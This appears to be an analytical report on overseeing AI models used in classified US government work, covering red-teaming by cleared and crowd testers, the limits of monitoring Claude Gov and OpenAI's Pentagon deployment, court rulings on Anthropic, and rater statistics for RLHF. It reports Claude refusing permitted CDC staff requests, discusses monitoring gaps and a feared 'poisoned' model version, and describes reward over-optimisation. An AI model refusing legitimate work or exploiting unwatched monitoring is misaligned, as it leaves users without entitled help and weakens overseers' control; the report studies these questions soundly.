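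The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. This would add a second opinion without widening access much. The centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government.

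### Crowds and small teams

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which anyone can try to break a model, and its tracker lists 19 such challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. One cleared expert holding 40 conversations a day, 220 days a year, would need more than 960 years to hold that many.

Most of the attacks in a large red-teaming dataset can come from a small share of the participants, though. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowd workers, but about 50 of those people wrote roughly 80 percent of them. Even that smaller group is larger than many compartments could provide. The team also released the attacks so other researchers could look for faults it had overlooked, which nobody outside the secure environment can do with the NNSA's year of work.

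The Pentagon has also tried crowds, on unclassified problems. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models for use in military medicine. They tested the models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four each. The total probably includes duplicates and trivial faults. The exercise shows that a crowd can be made up of experts, since these testers knew the work the models were meant to do. The Pentagon could use so many of them because the material was not classified.

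No known public study has given the same model to a cleared team and an open one and compared what they found. The nearest evidence comes from older research on software design. For *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (1992), Nielsen had three groups look for design faults in a telephone banking system. On average, a novice working alone found 22 percent of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41 percent, and a specialist who also knew that type of system found 60 percent. People who knew both testing and the subject did best, but even they missed two problems in five on average, so the number of testers matters too.

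Suppose each tester has a chance q of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. Then n testers will find it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table compares six cleared experts with 200 outsiders, using invented values of q:

| Flaw | Chance per expert | Six experts | Chance per outsider | 200 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable only with secret knowledge | 30% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
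| Ordinary but rare | 1% | 6% | 1% | 87% |

On these assumptions, each team reliably finds one kind of flaw and is almost useless for finding the other. The formula also overstates the experts' chance of finding flaws, because people who trained in the same agency tend to try the same things, so six more experts with the same training may add little.

### What cleared experts find and what they miss

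The case for cleared experts is strong wherever a tester needs secret knowledge to recognise a failure. The risk indicators are reasonable evidence of this, because Anthropic had its own red-teamers and still needed the NNSA to tell it what a dangerous nuclear conversation looks like. Similarly, only someone who knows the smugglers' code words can see that "the cousin" in the summariser's fluent summary should have been a boat.

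There is less evidence that such experts miss ordinary failures, but the nuclear classifier provides some. It passed a test that nuclear experts had helped design, with no false alarms, but then mistook conversations about the news for threats. Anyone who follows current affairs could have suggested testing for that. The failure shows that knowing a great deal about weapons is not enough to predict how the public will talk about them. It doesn't show that the NNSA's staff were poor testers, because the fault was in the choice of test prompts, for which both organisations were responsible.

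In a second example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found in 2025 that Claude was refusing some of its staff's prompts. The staff were using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to resolve the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Faults like this emerge when many people use a model for their real work, and testers in a secure room could easily miss them because they are all trying to make the model misbehave.

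Outsiders could first attack the public model, using every dialect and trick they can think of, and the cleared team could then concentrate on failures that involve secrets. This works well if the model that enters the facility is the one the outsiders tested, but less well after fine-tuning on classified data, which can introduce ordinary faults that only the cleared team can look for.

Developers may have little part in such testing even when no tuning is involved. The court found that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before officials approve it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises this work and can only respond to the feedback it receives. This keeps the testers independent of the vendor, but the engineers who could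 fix a fault may never learn of it if testers cannot describe it at a classification level they can share.

### When the only channel closes

Anthropic depended on good relations with the government to keep learning from the NNSA. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 2 March the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded that involved Anthropic's models, and issued stop-work orders to the company. An agency spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology.

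The court's account does not list the projects that stopped, so it is unclear whether the nuclear testing was among them. A preliminary injunction restored the earlier position on 26 March. There is no known public statement on whether NNSA staff have tested a Claude model since.

Anthropic could keep running its classifier throughout the dispute because it already had the list. But the NNSA based that list on attacks against models from 2024, and newer models may give help that the older ones could not. Only people with the right clearances can update the list. The dispute put the nuclear testing at risk, even though it had nothing to do with the quality of that testing.

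More channels would reduce this problem. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could set up similar work with the NNSA, and CAISI's agreements give the Energy Department's experts a way to reach several companies' models. But a developer that wants its own staff to work with classified material will have to wait. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and at that pace a company that applied in December 2026 would get one in mid-2028.

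## Who reviews outputs on classified networks

Anthropic can run software over the public's conversations with Claude and have staff read the ones it flags, as it did with the nuclear classifier, but it can do neither on the Pentagon's classified networks. This became public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and both sides had to describe in court how Claude runs on military systems. OpenAI had published parts of its own agreement with the Pentagon just over a week earlier. The court record and the published parts of OpenAI's agreement are the best public evidence about who checks a model's answers when very few people may see them.

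### Claude Gov

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic builds for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic promised in its announcement that these models would refuse less when working with classified material, as Özden noted in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026).

In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the monitoring works. Its account relies mostly on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, which the government did not rebut. The government had a strong reason to rebut them if it could, so the account is probably accurate about what it covers.

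The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, software monitors conversations in real time and sometimes intervenes, and users agree to a policy that bans certain uses. Monitoring in Claude Gov is much more limited. A program records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves.

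If an analyst asked the intercept summariser for everything a particular American said on the phone last month, the program might well give that prompt a high score, but the score would be in a record that Anthropic cannot open. The court did not identify anyone who reads these records, or any score at which somebody has to act. The program also scores only prompts, so a proper request for a summary would presumably get a low score even if the summary changed "might go on Thursday" to "leaves on Thursday".

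Anthropic cannot see the prompts sent to its model on classified networks. Once the model is in place, the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and its lawyers told the appeals court in Washington that there was no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which must then pass the government's tests. This helps reviewers because what they learn about the model's behavior stays true until the next model arrives, but a fault they find on the first day may also remain until then.

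That leaves the usage policy, whose military version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks that a machine carries out without human involvement. The California court found that these bans were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic would learn of a violation by the Pentagon only if somebody with access told it.

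### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards, including classifiers that it can update. OpenAI says these safeguards let it verify independently that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government use the system, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

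| | Claude Gov (California court) | OpenAI's agreement (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Gives each prompt a risk score | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Can the company see the results? | No | Implied, but OpenAI gives no details |
| Can the software block an answer? | No | Not stated |
| Company staff with a role after deployment | None described | Cleared engineers and researchers |
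| Limits on use | Two outright bans | Any lawful use, with limits mostly tied to existing law |

If the system works as OpenAI describes it, the company has its own evidence of how the military uses its models, which Anthropic never had. But the contract language that OpenAI quotes covers only permitted uses, not classifiers or staff, so the public has only OpenAI's description of those. The amended contract has a "System Oversight" section that might cover them, but it is blacked out.

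The quoted limits are also narrower than Anthropic's. The clause on autonomous weapons bars the models from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The quoted text partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (January 2023), but the phrase "applicable law", which governs everything else, has no date.

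OpenAI's second argument is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost radio contact, but less so for a weapon with a working data link, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the order.

On 2 March OpenAI added terms that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and "deliberate" tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. Whether a use breaks these terms depends partly on the user's intent, which a classifier cannot determine from a prompt. A request to summarise a man's messages looks much the same whether he is a smuggler abroad or a teacher in Ohio. A cleared researcher who is allowed to see the request could ask the analyst who the man is.

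The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Using an OpenAI model to summarise intercepts at the NSA would therefore require a new agreement, whose terms could differ from these.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

OpenAI does not say whether the phrase describes someone who approves each sensitive use before it happens or someone who receives a monthly report.

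It does not give the number of people either, which limits how much they can review. Suppose that military staff send 100,000 prompts a day and the classifiers flag 1 percent of them. At three minutes each, the 1,000 flagged prompts would take 50 hours to read, a full day's work for about seven people. Two researchers would get through about 300 and have no time for the 99 percent that were not flagged, including any the classifiers missed.

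OpenAI does not say what these people are allowed to read. They may not have access to every compartment, so they may see flagged prompts from some users and none from others. The most sensitive uses would be the hardest for them to see. They might get only a score and a category, which would show that something had happened but not whether it was a problem.

It is also unclear whether reviewers can stop a use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, which suggests that it could set the classifiers to block some requests. The only remedy it names for a breach of contract is termination. A company might do that over a proven case of mass surveillance, but it is unlikely to do so over an ambiguous request from one analyst, and most of what reviewers find is likely to be ambiguous.

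The cleared researchers cannot freely describe a dangerous mistake involving classified data to the colleagues in San Francisco who train the next version. Their independence is also limited, because they work for the supplier and need the customer's permission to keep their access.

### The agreements of May 2026

Even less is public about the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies. No known published term specifies who reviews the models' outputs, whether the supplier can see any of them, or whether the supplier's software can block a request.

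The May agreements presumably contain "any lawful use" language, because in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put it into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the terms of its own agreement to every AI company, but there is no public confirmation that another supplier got the same classifiers or the same role for its staff. The Pentagon also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. Such a group could discuss faults that several models share, but nothing it has produced is known to be public.

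### Who should set the limits

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

The Pentagon argues that Congress, the courts and the president decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders proposed in a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a ban. An officer would understandably not want to depend on that call. According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could build in restrictions that the military could not monitor, and that Claude had already refused some government tasks. On this view, a supplier's ability to shape the model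 is a danger whatever the supplier's motives.

Making Anthropic's case to officials, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company said it based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing military expertise.

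A company that cannot watch its model's outputs for failures has good reason to want such bans, since it can at least try to keep the model out of the work where failures would do the most harm. But Anthropic could not check whether anyone obeyed the bans. OpenAI criticized rival companies on this point, saying they had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

In an internal memo that the news site The Information says it obtained, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, within hours of the Pentagon's break with his own company, and before OpenAI added its terms on surveillance. Still, outsiders can't show that he was wrong without knowing what the classifiers catch and what happens next. OpenAI can probably see more than Anthropic could, but its written limits are weaker, at least on weapons.

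### Two courts on a vendor's influence

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently. The law before the California court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, covers the risk that "any person" may do so or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use.

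In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. It dropped that argument within weeks, once it became clear that the company had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The court answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge found that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also noted that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

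A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority considered how Anthropic trains Claude before delivery on a written "constitution", a set of principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. In the majority's words, the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", and these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The lack of a kill switch did not resolve the majority's concern, because Anthropic's influence was already inside the model.

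The courts also weighed similar events differently. The California judge treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a fault that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix, while the Pentagon used them as proof that a supplier's choices can interfere with government work. An Anthropic executive had also asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The California judge found that Anthropic did nothing to stop that use and that Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to it. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over an overseas operation because it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

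Neither ruling fully addresses the concern behind the other. Anthropic does influence Claude, and tests made of typical tasks could miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations, so the Pentagon's worry is real even if nobody at Anthropic means any harm. But the same is true of every supplier that trains its models to refuse anything, including OpenAI, which says it will not supply models without safety training. The majority tied the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, so a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" may be safe from exclusion. The ruling still gives suppliers a reason to train their military models to be less cautious. This matters for oversight because trained refusals are among the few safeguards that work when no reviewer is reading the output.

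Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested at that hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

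### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

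In California, Anthropic won on most of its claims. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government had already appealed the judge's preliminary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. The California ruling is against the wider measures, such as the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

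The Pentagon changed suppliers without waiting for the courts. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff until the beginning of September, 180 days later, to remove Anthropic's products. The March injunction did not prevent the switch, because the judge had left the Pentagon free to choose other companies. According to Michael, most of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by September. However, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, started using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in the California case.

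When the supplier changes, some of what reviewers have learned also stops being useful. An analyst who has found that one model drops conditions from its summaries knows to look for missing ones. The replacement may confuse two speakers instead, and the analyst will not know to check for that until it has happened a few times. No public document shows whether the Pentagon passed any record of Claude's faults to the teams testing its replacements, or whether it kept the old risk scores.

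### What still reaches the developer

Some feedback still reaches developers outside classified networks. The Pentagon can send Anthropic comments and requests, and cloud companies and contractors can pass on complaints. A user can also reproduce a fault with invented data, for example by writing a transcript of a fake phone call about a shipment and a permit, having the model summarize it, and sending the bad summary to the developer.

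All of these depend on someone noticing the fault and wanting to report it:

| Failure | Who would notice | Would the developer hear? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a proper request | The user, immediately | Probably |
| A summary changes "might" to "will" | Someone who checks the intercept | Rarely |
| A summary leaves out an important name | Someone who reads the whole intercept | Rarely |
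| The model helps with a use the contract forbids | The user, who wanted the help | Only through a whistleblower |
| Many small errors lean the same way | Someone who compares hundreds of answers | Only if the agency gives someone that job |

The developer therefore gets a distorted sample. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 requests and wrongly helps with another 100, and users report half of the refusals but only 2 percent of the cases where it helped. The developer receives 52 reports, and 50 of them are about refusals. If the developer trains the next model on those reports, that model will refuse less and may well help more often when it shouldn't.

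The court record fits this pattern. Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Claude may have performed well, but the company would probably have heard the same if the summariser had been turning possibilities into certainties for a year, because its readers would have had no reason to complain. The only specific fault the ruling described was a set of refusals.

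Asking questions is also risky for a supplier. Michael's memo listed the executive's question about the military operation among the reasons for calling Anthropic a risk. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task. If the worry was about Claude's ability, a developer with no access to outputs needs to ask that kind of question.

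An agency could send developers more information without revealing secrets. Claude Gov's program already records risk scores, so officials could release a monthly count of high scores by type, much as the NNSA released its list of nuclear risk indicators. They could also have an analyst check a random sample of summaries against the intercepts and report the error rate. Officials would first have to decide that the figures were unclassified, which isn't certain. Checking the sample would also take time from the few analysts who label the training data.

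## What statistics says about a small rater pool

Suppose the six analysts from the earlier illustration supply every comparison for the intercept summariser. The objection that six is too few could refer to three different problems. One analyst may mishear a call or click on the wrong summary. All six may have learned the same wrong meaning for a phrase. And one analyst's taste for short summaries can affect the thousands of labels that analyst supplies. Adding similar analysts would reduce the effect of slips and personal tastes, but it wouldn't correct the shared misunderstanding.

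### Noise

Imagine that analysts score each summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the call. Call the reliability of one analyst's scores r. It runs from 0, when the scores are pure chance, to 1, when they reflect only real differences between summaries. If k analysts score every summary and the agency averages their scores, the reliability of the average is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910. When r is 0.3, three raters give a reliability of 0.56, five give 0.68 and ten give 0.81, so the first few extra raters help most. All six analysts together would give 0.72.

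Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity of meaning. The reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of all 13. They then repeated the scoring twice with new raters. The formula closely predicted the agreement between the two new sets of averages, even with only two ratings per word pair. An agency could therefore estimate how much adding raters would improve reliability by asking just two analysts to score the same summaries.

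The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable. For this reason, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies it to five AI judges from different companies, treats the result as an upper bound. The formula also applies only to averaged scores. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes, so the figures above are only a rough guide to preference labelling.

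Collecting more opinions on each comparison takes a small pool a long time. If all six analysts judged every one of the 33,000 comparisons rather than sharing them out, each would need about 69 working weeks instead of eleven. Clearer instructions may improve the ratings with less work. If they raised r from 0.3 to 0.5, three analysts would reach 0.75, slightly better than six analysts with the old instructions.

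### Shared bias

Now suppose the smugglers have a phrase that means "no", but the analysts' training course taught them that it means "probably". They will all give too high a score to a summary that says the shipment will probably leave on Thursday. The expected squared error of their average score is

b² + v/k

where b is the bias common to the pool and v is the variance between raters. If b is 0.5 and v is 1, four raters have an error of 0.50 and a hundred have an error of 0.26. No number of such raters gets it below 0.25. Four people without the bias would match that limit, and so do slightly better than the hundred.

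The Spearman–Brown figure gives no warning of this, because it climbs towards 1 as the pool grows, whatever the value of b.

The source of new raters therefore matters. Adding four graduates of the same course to the six analysts would cut the error from 0.42 to 0.35. Replacing two of the six with people who learned the phrase correctly somewhere else would cut it to 0.28 without enlarging the pool. But those two people would need access to the compartment, and an agency may find it easier to give access to more of its own staff.

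A cleared pool can also be less biased than the public. Uncleared linguists unfamiliar with the smugglers' slang might all share a bias of two points. Their mean squared error would then be at least 4, however many of them the agency hired, compared with 0.42 for the six analysts.

### The same people, thousands of times

Suppose the agency wants to know whether analysts across the intelligence community would prefer short summaries or longer, more cautious ones. An analyst who likes brevity will probably choose the shorter summary again and again, so 500 labels from that person tell the agency much less than one label each from 500 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

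1 + (m − 1)c

Twenty raters who give 500 labels each produce 10,000 labels. If the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the design effect is about 26, and the 10,000 labels are equivalent to only about 385 independent ones.

More labels from the same twenty people would barely help, because the total can never exceed the number of raters divided by c, which is 400 here. The table shows what 33,000 labels would be worth with the same c:

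| Raters | Labels each | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,500 | 120 |
| 40 | 825 | 782 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 12,692 |

This calculation applies only when the raters are a sample used to estimate what a wider population prefers on average. If the six analysts are the only people who will ever read the summaries, they are the whole population, and asking only them loses nothing. The calculation also doesn't measure how useful the labels are for training. A reward model has to learn how thousands of different summaries compare, so labels on new calls add information even when they come from the same person. When each rater judges two models on the same calls, some of that person's habits cancel out in the comparison.

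There is good evidence that tests of models look more conclusive than they are when the analysis ignores that the same people rated many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations based on real ratings of the toxicity of social media comments. They calculated how many ratings it would take to distinguish a model that answered like the human raters from a copy with 30 percent of its answers randomly altered. When they treated each rating as independent, 500 were enough on seven of their eight measures. When they accounted for the same people rating whole batches of 20 comments, they needed 1,000 or 2,500, depending on the measure. Cleared analysts may each label thousands of items, so the gap could be larger for them.

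The same simulations suggest that a small pool limits some tests much more than others, and that some tests need more people than a compartment has. On 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, the smallest workable designs used 40 or 100 raters per conversation. On the toxicity data, one rater per comment was often enough.

### Why labels go out of date

As RLHF changes the summariser, the summariser begins to write summaries unlike any the analysts compared, and the reward model scores these less reliably. If the analysts usually preferred summaries that gave a day, the summariser may start to add one when the caller didn't mention any. Its scores keep rising while its summaries get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Lambert regards it as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward model is only a learned stand-in for what people want.

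Collecting more comparisons of the original summaries would not necessarily solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model unable to represent people's preferences exactly learns the approximation that best fits the answers in its training data. Even with unlimited training data, that approximation can be poor for the answers the language model gives later.

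The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it gathered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and had recent versions of the model write the answers. Lambert notes that developers widely assume this is necessary, but that there is little public evidence for it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small language model through four rounds of labelling and training, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most of the improvement came in the first three. The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, instead of only the latest.

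An agency should therefore keep its old comparisons and add to them. This might spare the six analysts some of the 23 weeks a year that two complete relabellings would take. Lambert points out that comparisons work best when the answers come from a closely related model, so the old ones would probably help less after a change of supplier.

Developers can also update the model continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched ordinary RLHF that used 200,000 collected in advance. For the six analysts, that would mean about seven weeks' work each instead of 69. Part of the gain came from choosing informative comparisons. A reward model also simulated the human choices, so real analysts might save much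 less.

### How far a few labels can go

The best recent estimate of what a small number of labels can support comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They proved that, in a simplified model of preference training, the average improvement in the quality of answers is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and σ is how much the quality of possible answers varies. K is how much training may change the model, measured as the KL divergence between its new and old answers. p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which indicates how well labels for one prompt carry over to others.

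The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. If labels are scarce, more training cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation, so a team with fewer labels should stop training sooner.

Because M is inside a logarithm, the limit falls more slowly than the number of labels. Cutting 33,000 comparisons to 3,300 lowers the limit by about 11 percent when p is 1 and about 20 percent when p is 0.01.

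Aouad and colleagues checked the pattern by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, and the fit was only slightly looser when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for this exact curve.

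This is encouraging for a small pool, but the experiment did not test the effect of shared bias. A single large reward model supplied all the labels and also served as the standard of quality, so the labeller was always right by definition. If the analysts misunderstand a phrase, the summariser could learn their mistake just as efficiently.

Developers can watch for over-optimisation by dividing the comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They train the language model against one reward model and stop when the other's scores no longer improve. In an example Lambert gives, the scores stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples. An agency could put three analysts' labels in each half, so that the second reward model doesn't learn the same personal tastes as the first. But if all six analysts picked up the same misunderstanding from a shared course,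 both reward models will learn it.

### Choosing what to label

Software can also choose which comparisons analysts see, in the hope of learning more from each one. Researchers disagree about which comparisons it should choose and whether choosing them helps.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models answer each prompt, then picked pairs of answers predicted to differ greatly in quality. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more of the selected pairs, about 40,000, to match training on the full set. Three older selection methods did worse than random choice for fine-tuning, partly because they often paired two good answers.

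*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, arguing that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. It reports more accurate reward models as a result. For the summariser, a near-tie might be two faithful summaries that mention the permit in different places. The analysts would take longer over such a pair and disagree more often, so this approach would suit a small pool poorly unless each label improved the model much more.

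The case for choosing pairs at random is also strong. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that using a selection method gave little or no improvement over random choice, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper tested only one method, on models with up to about 7 billion weights. That method did help stop the most fragile model from losing its general abilities. An agency might accept slower computing to save analysts' time, but only if selection reduced the number of labels needed.

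All of those experiments used AI judges or simulated choices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with real people's labels, on simulated control tasks such as moving through a maze. None of the methods it compared did better with selected comparisons than with random ones. These tasks are very different from summarising phone calls, but the result is a good reason to doubt that savings found with simulated raters will carry over to analysts.

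Selecting calls for review by the reward model's uncertainty could even make a shared bias harder to find. If the analysts all misunderstand a phrase in the same way, the model's predictions about it become confident, and the software stops selecting calls that contain it. Picking some calls at random would still include some with the phrase, but someone who knows its real meaning would have to review them.

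### Checking the labellers without an answer key

Disagreements alone don't show a manager which analysts are careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who answers some share of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. It calculates how many items an expert would have to inspect to tell an annotator who is careful on every item from one who is careful on only 80 or 90 percent of them.

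On three of four public datasets, checking an annotator took roughly 100 to 500 items. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, it took far fewer. At 300 items each and five minutes an item, checking the six analysts would take 150 hours of an expert's time. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need somebody to assess them. In a small compartment, the expert may well be one of the six analysts.

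Their alternative is to show an annotator some items twice, without a second person. The chance that the two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful analyst gives matching answers to about 95 of 100 repeated items, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time gives matching answers to about 86. The test is cheap, but it could flatter analysts who remember the calls. An analyst who makes the same mistake both times also passes.

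Liu and colleagues developed this test because preferences usually have no right answer. But part of the analysts' task does, because the man on the phone either committed to Thursday or didn't. An agency could mix in old calls whose meaning later events made clear, and check whether the analysts choose the faithful summary. Unlike repeated items, these calls could reveal an error that the whole pool shares.

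### The numbers nobody has published

The values of r, b and c above are illustrative, and the conclusions change a lot with them. If r were 0.6 instead of 0.3, all six analysts together would reach a reliability of 0.90 instead of 0.72. The 10,000 labels from twenty raters would be equivalent to about 1,670 independent labels if c were 0.01, but only about 99 if c were 0.2.

An agency could measure r by having two analysts score the same few hundred summaries. To measure c, it would also have to record who gave each label. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations often lack such records, but a classified system that logs its users' actions may already have them.

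The bias, b, is the hardest to measure because it can't be measured from the labels alone. To estimate it, the agency needs past judgments with known outcomes, or a competent person who trained elsewhere. Published tests of intelligence analysts offer some guide to r, and experiments on raters' backgrounds offer some guide to b. No agency is known to have published any of the three values for cleared staff comparing a model's answers.

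## Experiments on who the raters are

A shared bias comes from something the raters in a pool have in common, such as where they trained. To guess its size, an agency would need to know who is in its cleared pool and how much raters' backgrounds change what a model learns.

### Who holds clearances

US clearances go almost entirely to US citizens. Public data on other traits cover only parts of the cleared workforce. ODNI's *Annual Demographic Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) counts the permanent civilian staff of 18 intelligence organisations, including the CIA and the NSA. In *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security*, Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023) studied 976,858 service members, civilians and contractors connected to the US Navy and Marine Corps. About 70 percent of them had access to classified information at some point between 2017 and 2019.

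| | Intelligence civilians, 2023 | Navy-connected people, 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41.6% | 23.9% |
| Ethnic or racial minorities | 26.7% | 36.2% (a further 11.3% other or unknown) |
| Under 40 | Not reported | 63.7% |
| Active-duty military or reservists | None | 56.4% |

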